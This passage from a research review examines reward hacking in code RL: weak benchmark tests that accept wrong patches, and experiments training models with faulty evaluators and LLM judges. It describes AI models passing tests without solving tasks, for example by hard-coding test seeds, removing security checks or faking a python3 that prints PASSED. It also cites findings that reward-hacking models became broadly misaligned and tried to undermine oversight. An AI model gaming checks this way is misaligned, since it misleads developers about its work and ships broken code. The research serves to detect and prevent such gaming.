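OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which presented 500 expert-screened tasks, equates passing the tests that failed on the old code with solving the issue. The way people build these tasks ensures only that those tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix, which serves as the reference solution. Nobody has necessarily checked whether the tests judge any other patch correctly.

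The evaluator also has to read the test log correctly. Wu and colleagues cite an audit, UTBoost, in which fixing the log parser alone changed the results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

### Three accepted patches for one bug

Hunwicks reported in *HttpResponse doesn't handle memoryview objects* that Django, a framework for building websites, mishandled binary data from a PostgreSQL database. The data arrived as a *memoryview*, a Python object that gives access to a block of memory. Django sent a description of the object, such as `<memory at 0x7fcc47ab2648>`, instead of its contents. In the report's example, it should have sent "My Content".

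The developers' fix, which survives in Debian's *response.py*, converts any memoryview to ordinary bytes. The test, which Debian also distributes, tries a single value:

```python
r = HttpResponse(memoryview(b"memoryview"))
self.assertEqual(r.content, b"memoryview")
```

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches that would pass tests like this one without solving the issue. Three of its patches for this bug passed.

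| What the patch does with a memoryview | "memoryview" (tested) | "My Content" (in the issue) | A PNG image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the word "memoryview" | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Decodes the data as UTF-8 text and encodes it again | Correct | Correct | Crashes |
| Copies the bytes | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The first patch is cheating. The second could be an honest mistake, but it fails on much of the binary data that databases hold. A PNG file, for instance, starts with a byte that cannot begin UTF-8 text. The third patch is as good as the developers' fix. The evaluator gives all three a 1, so GRPO would reinforce them equally. A second test with different text would catch the first patch, but only a test with non-text data would catch the second.

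### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

Rajan's first audit used Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it received the issue, the first group of tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and was told to avoid that fix. It could propose up to three patches per task. Rajan ran 127 patches in which the attacker had expressed confidence, and 25 of them passed, covering 14 tasks.

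A patch that passes the tests may be correct, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference. Rajan first checked whether the text was identical, ignoring spacing and comments. For the remaining patches, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which inputs the issue described. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference, discarded inputs whose results differed between the two runs, and then ran it on each patch. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference.

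On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had only returned the reference fix. That left 11 hackable tasks out of 49, or 22.4%. Without the comparison, the figure would have been 28.6%. Rajan then repeated the audit with a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference and three times without.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue describes |
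|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, mean of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the excerpt, mean of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak or had too few attempts. With the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each run, but 35 different tasks across the three runs. Rajan recommends naming the attacker and reporting repeated runs.

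Comparing patches with the reference fix mattered most in the three runs where the attacker had not seen that fix. In those runs, 28 of the 91 passing patches were the reference fix. When a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the right one. The model may also have memorised some fixes, since OpenAI found that several leading models could reproduce reference solutions from SWE-bench Verified.

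A patch whose results differ from the reference's is not always wrong. One accepted patch gave different results only for an unusual way of writing a type annotation, which was not covered in the issue. Counting only the patches that a reader judged to be real hacks lowers Sonnet 4's rate to 16.3%. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so 21.8% is the safer figure for that attacker. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

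If weak tests inflate scores, models should pass hackable tasks more often than others. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on hackable tasks than on other tasks of similar rated difficulty. Most of this gap arises because only passable tasks can be hackable. When Rajan pooled the three attacker runs and compared hackable tasks only with other passable ones, a modest difference remained (p = 0.014).

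### Wrong fixes in real training data

Training data show what the tests have accepted from a model that was supposed to solve the task, rather than from an attacker told to cheat. Rajan examined SWE-smith, a collection whose creators put bugs into working code, so the reference solution just removes the bug. The creators released 5,016 trajectories, or full records of rollouts, that they had used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model learned by imitating these trajectories, not by reinforcement learning, but the tests served as a reward function because the creators used them to choose which trajectories to keep.

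Rajan took one trajectory per task from 12 code repositories, excluded patches whose text matched the reference, and could compare the behaviour of 873 of the remaining patches with the reference. Of these, 530 (60.7%) gave a different result from the reference on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue described.

Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 cases against the issue and classified 60 (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. One wrong fix checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a table. Another removed security checks from a login service. Many of the harmless differences were in ordering or formatting. In 15 of the harmless cases, the accepted patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

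A second reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 to be wrong. The rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. A third reviewer checked a random 40 cases and agreed with the first on 90% of them. No person labelled any of these cases. The reviewers were all language models from the same family as the model that wrote the comparison scripts, so they may miss the same errors.

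Similar checks found that 5.4% of 485 accepted patches in another training set, R2E-Gym, were wrong, as were 2.3% of 384 in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. The second figure comes from a stricter review, so the two are not directly comparable. Rajan did not test how training on these wrong fixes affects a model, but in reinforcement learning they would matter most on tasks the policy rarely solves.

### New tests that fail on the correct fix

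The obvious remedy is to add a test that the wrong patch fails, but the new test may also reject the correct fix. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for tasks with suspected weaknesses, and ran each one on the reference solution before using it. The reference solution passed 40 of the 111 tests and failed 65, or 61.9% of the 105 that gave a clear result. The other six crashed or did not run.

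The faults were often simple. One test from another run expected Django's `escape()` function to decode HTML entities, but the function encodes them. Other tests imported a module from the wrong place or passed the same argument twice.

A useful new test passes on the reference solution and fails on the wrong patch, and confirming this requires running it on both. A broken test also fails on the wrong patch, so it looks like a success if it is run only there. If a broken test entered the training environment, it might fail every rollout, and the task would give GRPO no training signal. It might also reward a patch that damages the program to suit the test.

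Rajan also used a language-model judge to decide whether each test blocked the wrong patch it targeted. Without a run on the reference patch, the judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but execution confirmed only one. Even with that run, 16 of the 42 predictions of a blocked patch that execution could check were wrong, because the test passed on both patches.

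The safeguard discarded tests that failed on the reference but kept those that crashed or that it had skipped, so a test that had never run could still reach the judge. Rajan now recommends counting errors and skips as failures. Later work checked both conditions by execution and produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. Other researchers have automated the whole cycle of attack and repair.

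A test that the reference solution passes may still reject other correct solutions. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that used the reference patches to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Before the main evaluation, its researchers found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that depended on details of the reference patch, and they revised or removed those tests.

Even people can find it hard to tell whether a patch that behaves differently from the reference is wrong. In PatchDiff, another study in the review, generated tests found suspicious differences from the reference in 260 of 877 accepted patches. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and classed 22 as incorrect, four as correct and 51 as uncertain. Issue reports often don't specify the correct behavior where two patches differ.

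### Tests that reject correct work

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct fixes. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the selection favoured tasks that a strong model failed, but the faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

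In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asked for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name was not in the task description, so a correct patch that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues at once, and the tests checked all three although the task described only one.

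Test suites can reward a model for remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. In training, a policy would earn the reward for recalling the original fix but not for writing a different correct one.

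OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. By July 2026 it had also audited SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software agents and researchers together marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), while human engineers marked 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

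This audit looked for tests that accept wrong fixes as well as tests that reject correct ones. The engineers judged low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones (80.3% + 30% − 100% = 10.3% of all tasks), whether through weak tests, memory or a lucky guess at an unstated requirement.

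### The repair of SWE-bench Pro

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. The table sorts the tasks by the main defect each repair addressed.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup could decide the score | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 |
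| The instruction gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Not all of the 480 tasks had been scored incorrectly. A task counts as repaired if any of its own files changed, and many changes only limited the evaluator to the relevant tests. Some defects did cause the evaluator to reject correct work. For example, one discarded task depended on a test that the evaluator always skipped because a program was missing, and the evaluator scored the skip as a failure.

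When an instruction omitted a requirement that a test checked, the engineers added it to the instruction and never changed the test. They did not explain how the reference solution met the requirement. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new text, and the repair went ahead only if that solution passed. This is a stronger check than running the reference solution again, because it tests the evaluator on a correct program by a different author. In one case, the instruction did not say that the suffix ".app" should be removed from an application's name. None of the five tested systems had solved that task, and all five solved it after the correction.

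Loosening a test can make it accept wrong fixes. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) requires a relaxed test to fail on the old code and pass on the reference, but gives an example that meets both conditions and is still too loose. That test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, including the wrong path `/tmp/pylint`.

Dan and colleagues also moved grading to a clean container, where the new version applies the agent's patch. The original evaluator ran the tests in the container that the agent had just used, so an agent could replace the `python3` program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get a score of 1. GenProg's PHP patches had been able to influence their own grading in much the same way. The new version also removes the original fixes from the repository history.

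On all 642 final tasks, the reference patch passes the tests and an empty patch fails. Rajan searched a sample of 100 tasks for wrong patches that would pass, and still found them for 23. One of these patches replaced a general query rewriter with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

The repair method helps explain why these weaknesses survived. One of its two main audits examined failed runs, which can reveal a test that rejects correct work but not a wrong patch that passes. The other compared instructions, tests and reference patches without running anything, and looked for changed behaviour that no test exercised. It could miss a weak test of a security option, such as the one with two arguments, because that test still exercises the option. The engineers did not write new tests, so they usually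 discarded tasks whose tests they found insufficient.

New tests can close such gaps when the requirement is clear. In one task from *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a patch removed most of the code instances that the description said to remove but left five, and the original tests accepted it. After the benchmark's creators extended the tests to the code that had not been covered, the same patch failed 5 of 74 checks, one for each remaining instance.

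## Controlled experiments on training with a faulty evaluator

Rajan's audits counted the wrong fixes that test suites accept but did not measure how those fixes affect a model in training. To measure that effect, researchers train the same model twice, once with a sound evaluator and once with a faulty one, and compare true performance. The harm ranges from none visible to so severe that the model gets almost nothing right.

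### Errors that strike at random

Suppose an evaluator accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right answer with probability b, whatever the answer looks like. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so right answers lead by

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If the evaluator accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (b = 0.2), right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.1, a difference of 0.7. With a perfect evaluator, the difference is 1.

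GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every score, which doesn't change right answers' average lead over wrong ones, and then divides by the standard deviation σ. Rad and colleagues show that the expected advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by (1 − a − b)/σ. If half of the policy's answers are right, this evaluator accepts 45% of all answers, σ is 0.50 and the gap in expected advantage is 1.41. A perfect evaluator would give a gap of 2, so training with this one still favors right answers, but only about 70% as strongly.

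The evaluator may accept a particular wrong answer in one group, but it will probably reject that answer the next time, so the policy cannot find a kind of wrong answer that reliably earns as much as a right one. In Rad and colleagues' model, wrong answers eventually disappear as long as right answers earn more on average. If both earn the same, training has no direction, and if wrong answers earn more, training makes the policy worse. Their experiments with a small Qwen model on Python tasks also showed training switch from improving the policy to making it worse when wrong answers earned more.

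The policy can take a long time to catch up, especially on hard tasks. If only 1% of its answers are right, the same error rates reduce the gap from 10.05 to 2.26. A run with a fixed number of steps may well end before the policy has caught up.

False acceptances also tend to do more harm than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that, with a lead of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model reached 14.6% when false acceptances dominated and 16.0% when false rejections did, compared with 20.8% without errors. Under the formula, one possible reason is that when most answers are wrong, false acceptances produce a larger σ, which narrows the gap. For example, with a lead of 0.7 on a task where 90% of answers are wrong, σ is 0.48 and the gap is 1.45 if all the errors are false acceptances, but σ is 0.26 and the gap is 2.74 if they are all false rejections. Late in training, false rejections become the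 bigger problem because they keep penalising a policy that is nearly always right.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on a larger model, Qwen3 8B, using short Python exercises. With probability p, they inverted every test result for a group of rollouts. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its correct value, or 40% when p is 0.3. The model's validation score, 0.890 without errors, fell by less than one point at error rates up to 20%, by two points at 30%, and substantially at 40%. These losses are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

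Inverting the rewards of single rollouts instead of whole groups seemed to do more damage. With 10% of rollouts inverted, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.884 without errors, but this result is noisy and comes from only two runs. Tolerance for errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B lost about four points on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of the questions had inverted rewards, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though right answers still earned 0.4 more reward on average than wrong ones.

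Plesner and colleagues drew new evaluator errors each time a problem came up, so their experiments do not cover repeated errors, such as a weak test suite that accepts the same wrong program every time.

### Planted errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues introduced evaluator errors that depend on the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the correct result, so they could track true performance throughout training. Training ran for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 additional questions.

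| Evaluator used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
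| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

False rejections mainly delayed learning. The policy first stopped using displayed formulas and then learned arithmetic almost as well as before. An evaluator that rejected every answer in English caused a longer delay but did not prevent learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A policy cannot work around an evaluator that rejects every answer on some topic, because it gets no useful signal there.

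Accepting near misses caused a plateau because the evaluator was soon accepting almost every answer. Qwen's score rose from 20.6% to 69.2%, but the untrained model scores 53.3% when it samples its words less randomly, so training with this evaluator may have taught it little arithmetic.

The two trigger words earned the same reward but led to very different results. With "Certainly", the models started with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote a short program they couldn't run and made up its output. For the sum above, one model made up an output of about −33.05, while the correct answer is 79.637.

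Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what usually accompanies the trigger. They define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t as

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

where A* is the advantage that a perfect evaluator would give. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a phrase occurs in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. Rewarding such a phrase also reinforces good work. If it occurs in one right answer and both wrong ones, C is −0.33, and rewarding it reinforces mostly bad work.

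To test this explanation, they trained OLMo 51 more times, each time rewarding a different three-token phrase. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase that earns full marks | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
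| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but did no visible harm. This phrase was rarer at the start, and correct answers without it earned just as much reward. This fits the "winner takes all" drift in Rad and colleagues' model, in which the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours displaces the other.

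The evaluator's initial error rate did not predict these results. The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common before training, but one run ended at 68% and the other at 2%. Egashira and colleagues also tested an evaluator that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of accepted wrong answers, so the evaluator made fewer errors at the start. Yet it produced worse models than the two-sided version, especially for OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably trains the policy to answer too high or too low, whereas errors on both sides tend to balance out.

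The outcome also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during the run, so that fault did not harm it. But accepting nearly correct answers, which had only stalled the other two models, made this one worse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. It could already produce nearly correct answers, and the evaluator gave no extra reward for exact ones.

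Triggers that worked only some of the time were less dangerous. When "python" earned full marks in half of cases, the models did not learn to exploit it. A wrong answer containing the word then earned 0.5 on average, and a right answer earned 1, so answering correctly still brought more reward. When the trigger worked in 80% of cases, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely.

The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Egashira and colleagues also used a correct evaluator on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

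### Weak tests that nobody planted

Rajan had called for comparing training on flawed tasks with training on repaired ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a version of this comparison using the existing tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three tests, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated ones.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of the exercises. The reward came from the original tests in five runs and from the extra tests alone in five others. Everything else was the same, including the random seeds and the 400 training steps. Zhang then used extra tests to score all the models on 292 exercises they had not trained on. Zhang had fixed the main comparison and its threshold before seeing any results.

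The models trained with the extra tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The upper 95% confidence bound was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as the largest acceptable loss. During training, however, measured reward was 8.37 points higher with the original, weaker tests. A developer reading only the training curve would have thought those tests produced a much better model.

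The small gap is less reassuring because the models learned so little. Both sets of runs improved on the original model by less than 3 points on new MBPP exercises and less than 2 on a second benchmark, HumanEval+. The gain over all 292 exercises was about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 would be more than a third of it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 65 points, so a faulty evaluator could reduce the gain by much more.

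Zhang counted an answer as a false acceptance if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, then classified the 2,821 resulting cases under written rules. Only 47.57% were verified as wrong programs, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit. Earlier versions of the rules gave 68.84% and 59.91%. The extra tests evidently reject some correct programs, so part of the 8.37-point difference probably reflects their errors rather than those of the original tests.

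A small audit before training predicted which exercises would produce false acceptances. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and ran both the original and the extra tests on them. An exercise's "leakiness" was the fraction of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. Leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded answers during training that were false acceptances. On exercises the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the others. Fixing the tests for the 18 worst exercises would remove about half of the false acceptances.

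Such an audit works only if the policy's mistakes during training resemble those it made before. Zhang found that they did, and distinguished two ways false acceptances can arise. In *selection*, the policy makes the same mistakes as before and the weak tests happen to accept some of them. In *learned exploitation*, the policy learns from the reward to make accepted mistakes more often, and may find new ones.

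Several findings support selection as the explanation. False acceptances made up about 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang also sampled new programs from the untrained models to examine 11 recurring errors. For nine of these errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common among falsely accepted programs before training as afterwards. The most frequent error came from 55 different programs, all verified as wrong, so the policy had not settled on one program that happened to pass. A search for signs of deliberate test-cheating found none.

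Training could still have reinforced these errors while their share stayed flat. In the simple multiplicative model of GRPO, right and wrong programs that earn the same reward keep a constant ratio. The share of false acceptances among rewarded answers would therefore stay flat on each task, even as accepted wrong programs replaced rejected ones. This could have happened in some of the groups in Zhang's data. In about 12% of groups with at least one accepted answer, every accepted answer was wrong, so wrong programs received all the positive advantage.

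Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B. The audit's rank correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama, and 45% and 63% of their false acceptances, respectively, were verified as wrong. New 800-step runs of both models also showed no growth in the share of groups containing only false acceptances. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence against such growth, but the Llama runs would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

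These models are very small by current standards. A stronger model can write programs that a small one almost never writes, including ones tailored to the tests, and a longer run gives training more time to reinforce a rare success. The 800-step runs also used the same 250 exercises, so they provide little evidence about longer programming tasks, where tests leave more behaviour unchecked.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

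A proof by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, helps explain how both experiments can be right. They analyse a simple policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers to one prompt and learns from exact average rewards instead of samples. In the simplest case, where the answers share no features, training pushes each answer's score, which determines its probability, at the rate

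π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. An error matters most when it gives a high reward to an answer that the policy already produces fairly often.

Errors are *harmful* if they draw the policy towards bad answers or slow its progress towards good ones, and *benign* if they hardly change the course of training. An error is generally benign when the reward it gives a wrong answer is still below the policy's initial average reward, or when the policy almost never gives that answer. In the second case, longer training requires the probability of giving the answer to be exponentially smaller, so an error that is benign over 400 steps may not be benign over 40,000.

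An evaluator's error can even help training. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average true reward is 0.16. The next table shows the push on each answer, first with the true rewards and then with an evaluator that wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0.

| Answer | Probability | Push with true rewards | Push with the error |
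|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | +0.0084 | +0.0099 |
| Mediocre | 30% | +0.1020 | −0.0030 |
| Bad | 69% | −0.1104 | −0.0069 |

With the true rewards, training pushes the policy twelve times as strongly toward the mediocre answer as toward the excellent one, because the mediocre answer is more common. With the error, training pushes it only toward the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near a mediocre answer of this kind for an arbitrarily long time. For the same reason, giving partial credit can slow training when the policy is much likelier to produce partly right answers than fully right ones. An error can help in this way only when some answers have intermediate true quality, so the benefit does not arise in the two experiments above, where answers are either right or wrong.

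Egashira and colleagues' results fit the other two categories well. The "python" error was harmful for the base models but benign for the instruction-tuned model, which never wrote the word.

It is harder to tell whether Zhang's false acceptances did harm. Some of the wrong programs were common before training and earned full reward, so they could well have been harmful on their own tasks. Shang and colleagues' analysis covers a single prompt, so it doesn't show whether an error on one task affects others. In the arithmetic experiment, every question was new, but writing "python" earned full marks on all of them, so the habit could spread to every question. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP exercise earns nothing on the next, so its damage may be limited to that exercise and barely change the average over new ones.

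Zhang tested whether training with weak tests hurt performance on held-out exercises that the audit had flagged as having weak tests. On these exercises, the Qwen models trained with weak tests did 1.60 points worse than the others, but the DeepSeek models trained with weak tests did 1.39 points better. Zhang treats these comparisons as exploratory, and they show no consistent sign of harm.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the literature in a similar way, by separating errors that a policy can exploit from those it cannot. They put Zhang's weak tests in the second group, but this classification is partly circular, because the evidence that the policy could not exploit the tests is that it did not. Errors tied to single questions can also be harmful. The survey cites a study that replaced answer keys with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5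 points with 10% of the keys replaced, and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. The wrong keys also made the evaluator reject right answers, which weak tests don't necessarily do.

### From learned hacks to wider misbehaviour

All these experiments measured performance on the trained task or similar ones. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to exploit faulty coding environments also became broadly misaligned. The models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight, although the training had not directly rewarded any of this.

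MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a remedy, known as *inoculation prompting*. When the training prompt described exploiting the tests as acceptable, the models still learned to exploit them, but the behaviour did not spread. This suggests that the spread depends on the models associating cheating with bad conduct in general, and not just on the reward for a particular trick.

Two groups tried to reproduce the result on open models in 2026. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. When the prompt described the exploits, all four learned to use them, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The worst run they list for this setting averaged a 6.4% misalignment rate, and the largest GPT-OSS model showed little increase in misalignment.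 In another setting, some of the models learned about the exploits from synthetic documents. One Olmo model in that setting tried to frame a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but its average misalignment rate over all the tests was 12.8%.

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misalignment rose as the model learned to exploit the tests, but not in runs where it never learned to do so. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level in the runs without exploitation, whereas Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it in their models.

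Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model by first training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this view when questioned, even when challenged. But after it learned to exploit the tests, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. The documents made the misalignment worse, possibly by strengthening the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour that they were meant to break.

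In both reproductions, the prompts or documents told the models what the exploits were. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts. Zhang notes that they lack the cheating that seems to drive the wider misbehaviour, but did not test the trained models for that misbehaviour.

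## Language-model judges tested on ordinary answers

Egashira and colleagues planted the words that earned full marks in their arithmetic experiments. Language-model judges can also give full marks for certain words that nobody planted. Two research groups encountered this in 2025, when judges that had done well on fixed sets of answers began to reward nonsense in training.

### Correct answers that rules reject

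Developers use judges because rule-based checkers reject some correct answers. If the answer key gives an angle as π/4 and the policy answers 45°, a checker with no rule for converting degrees to radians rejects it.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (earlier titled *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*), Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o label each as right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 answers. The table shows how many of a strong model's correct answers each of three popular checkers rejected.

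| Checker | Four mathematics sets | Average | General science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8–22% | 14% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5–14% | 8% | 42% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 5–12% | 7% | 53% |

At least about 99% of the mathematics answers that the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar comparison on a model's own rollouts. The developers discarded two checkers early on, and warn that Math-Verify can still misjudge unusual formats.

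### How developers validate a judge

A judge usually receives the question, the answer key and the policy's answer, so it has more to go on than the reward model that never received the story. To validate it, developers label a set of answers by hand and count how often the judge agrees. Many report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

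If the judge and the labeller agree on 94% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88, high enough that most researchers would call the judge good.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models set up risk predictions, describes a fairly careful validation. The researchers labelled 105 answers from five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, covering every type of prompt, plus 45 answers chosen because they were unusual or hard to score. When a newer release replaced one of the models, they also labelled 21 answers from the new release. A policy in training changes with every update, so the same care would require new labels throughout the run.

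The code that reads the verdict also needs checking. In a first run for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the code recorded 190 of a small model's trivia answers as correct and none as incorrect, because it searched each verdict for the string "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT". The researchers noticed because they had already read some wrong answers. In training, the same bug would have rewarded every answer the judge marked incorrect.

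### A more accurate judge that trained a worse model

Huang and colleagues combined the Hugging Face checker with a judge that saw only the answers the checker had rejected. On one training set, DeepscaleR, the checker accepted 93.5% of correct answers. A small judge with 1.5 billion parameters recovered half of the rest, which gives

0.935 + 0.065 × 0.50 = 0.968

They then fine-tuned this judge on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that matched GPT-4o's. The fine-tuned judge recovered 58% of the rejected correct answers, for a total of 97.3%. They also tried general-verifier, a judge that another group had fine-tuned.

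Next they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using each combination as the reward. Two of the last three columns show average scores on mathematics benchmarks, each after training on a different set. The other shows average scores on graduate-level science questions after training on science. All scores come from the best checkpoint of each run.

| Reward | Correct answers accepted on the fixed set | Mathematics (DeepscaleR) | Mathematics (Skywork-OR1) | Science |
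|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 93.5% | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then the original small judge | 96.8% | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned small judge | 97.3% | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 98.7% | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning made the small judge more accurate on the fixed set but worse as a reward. On science, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge scored slightly below the untrained policy's 36.4.

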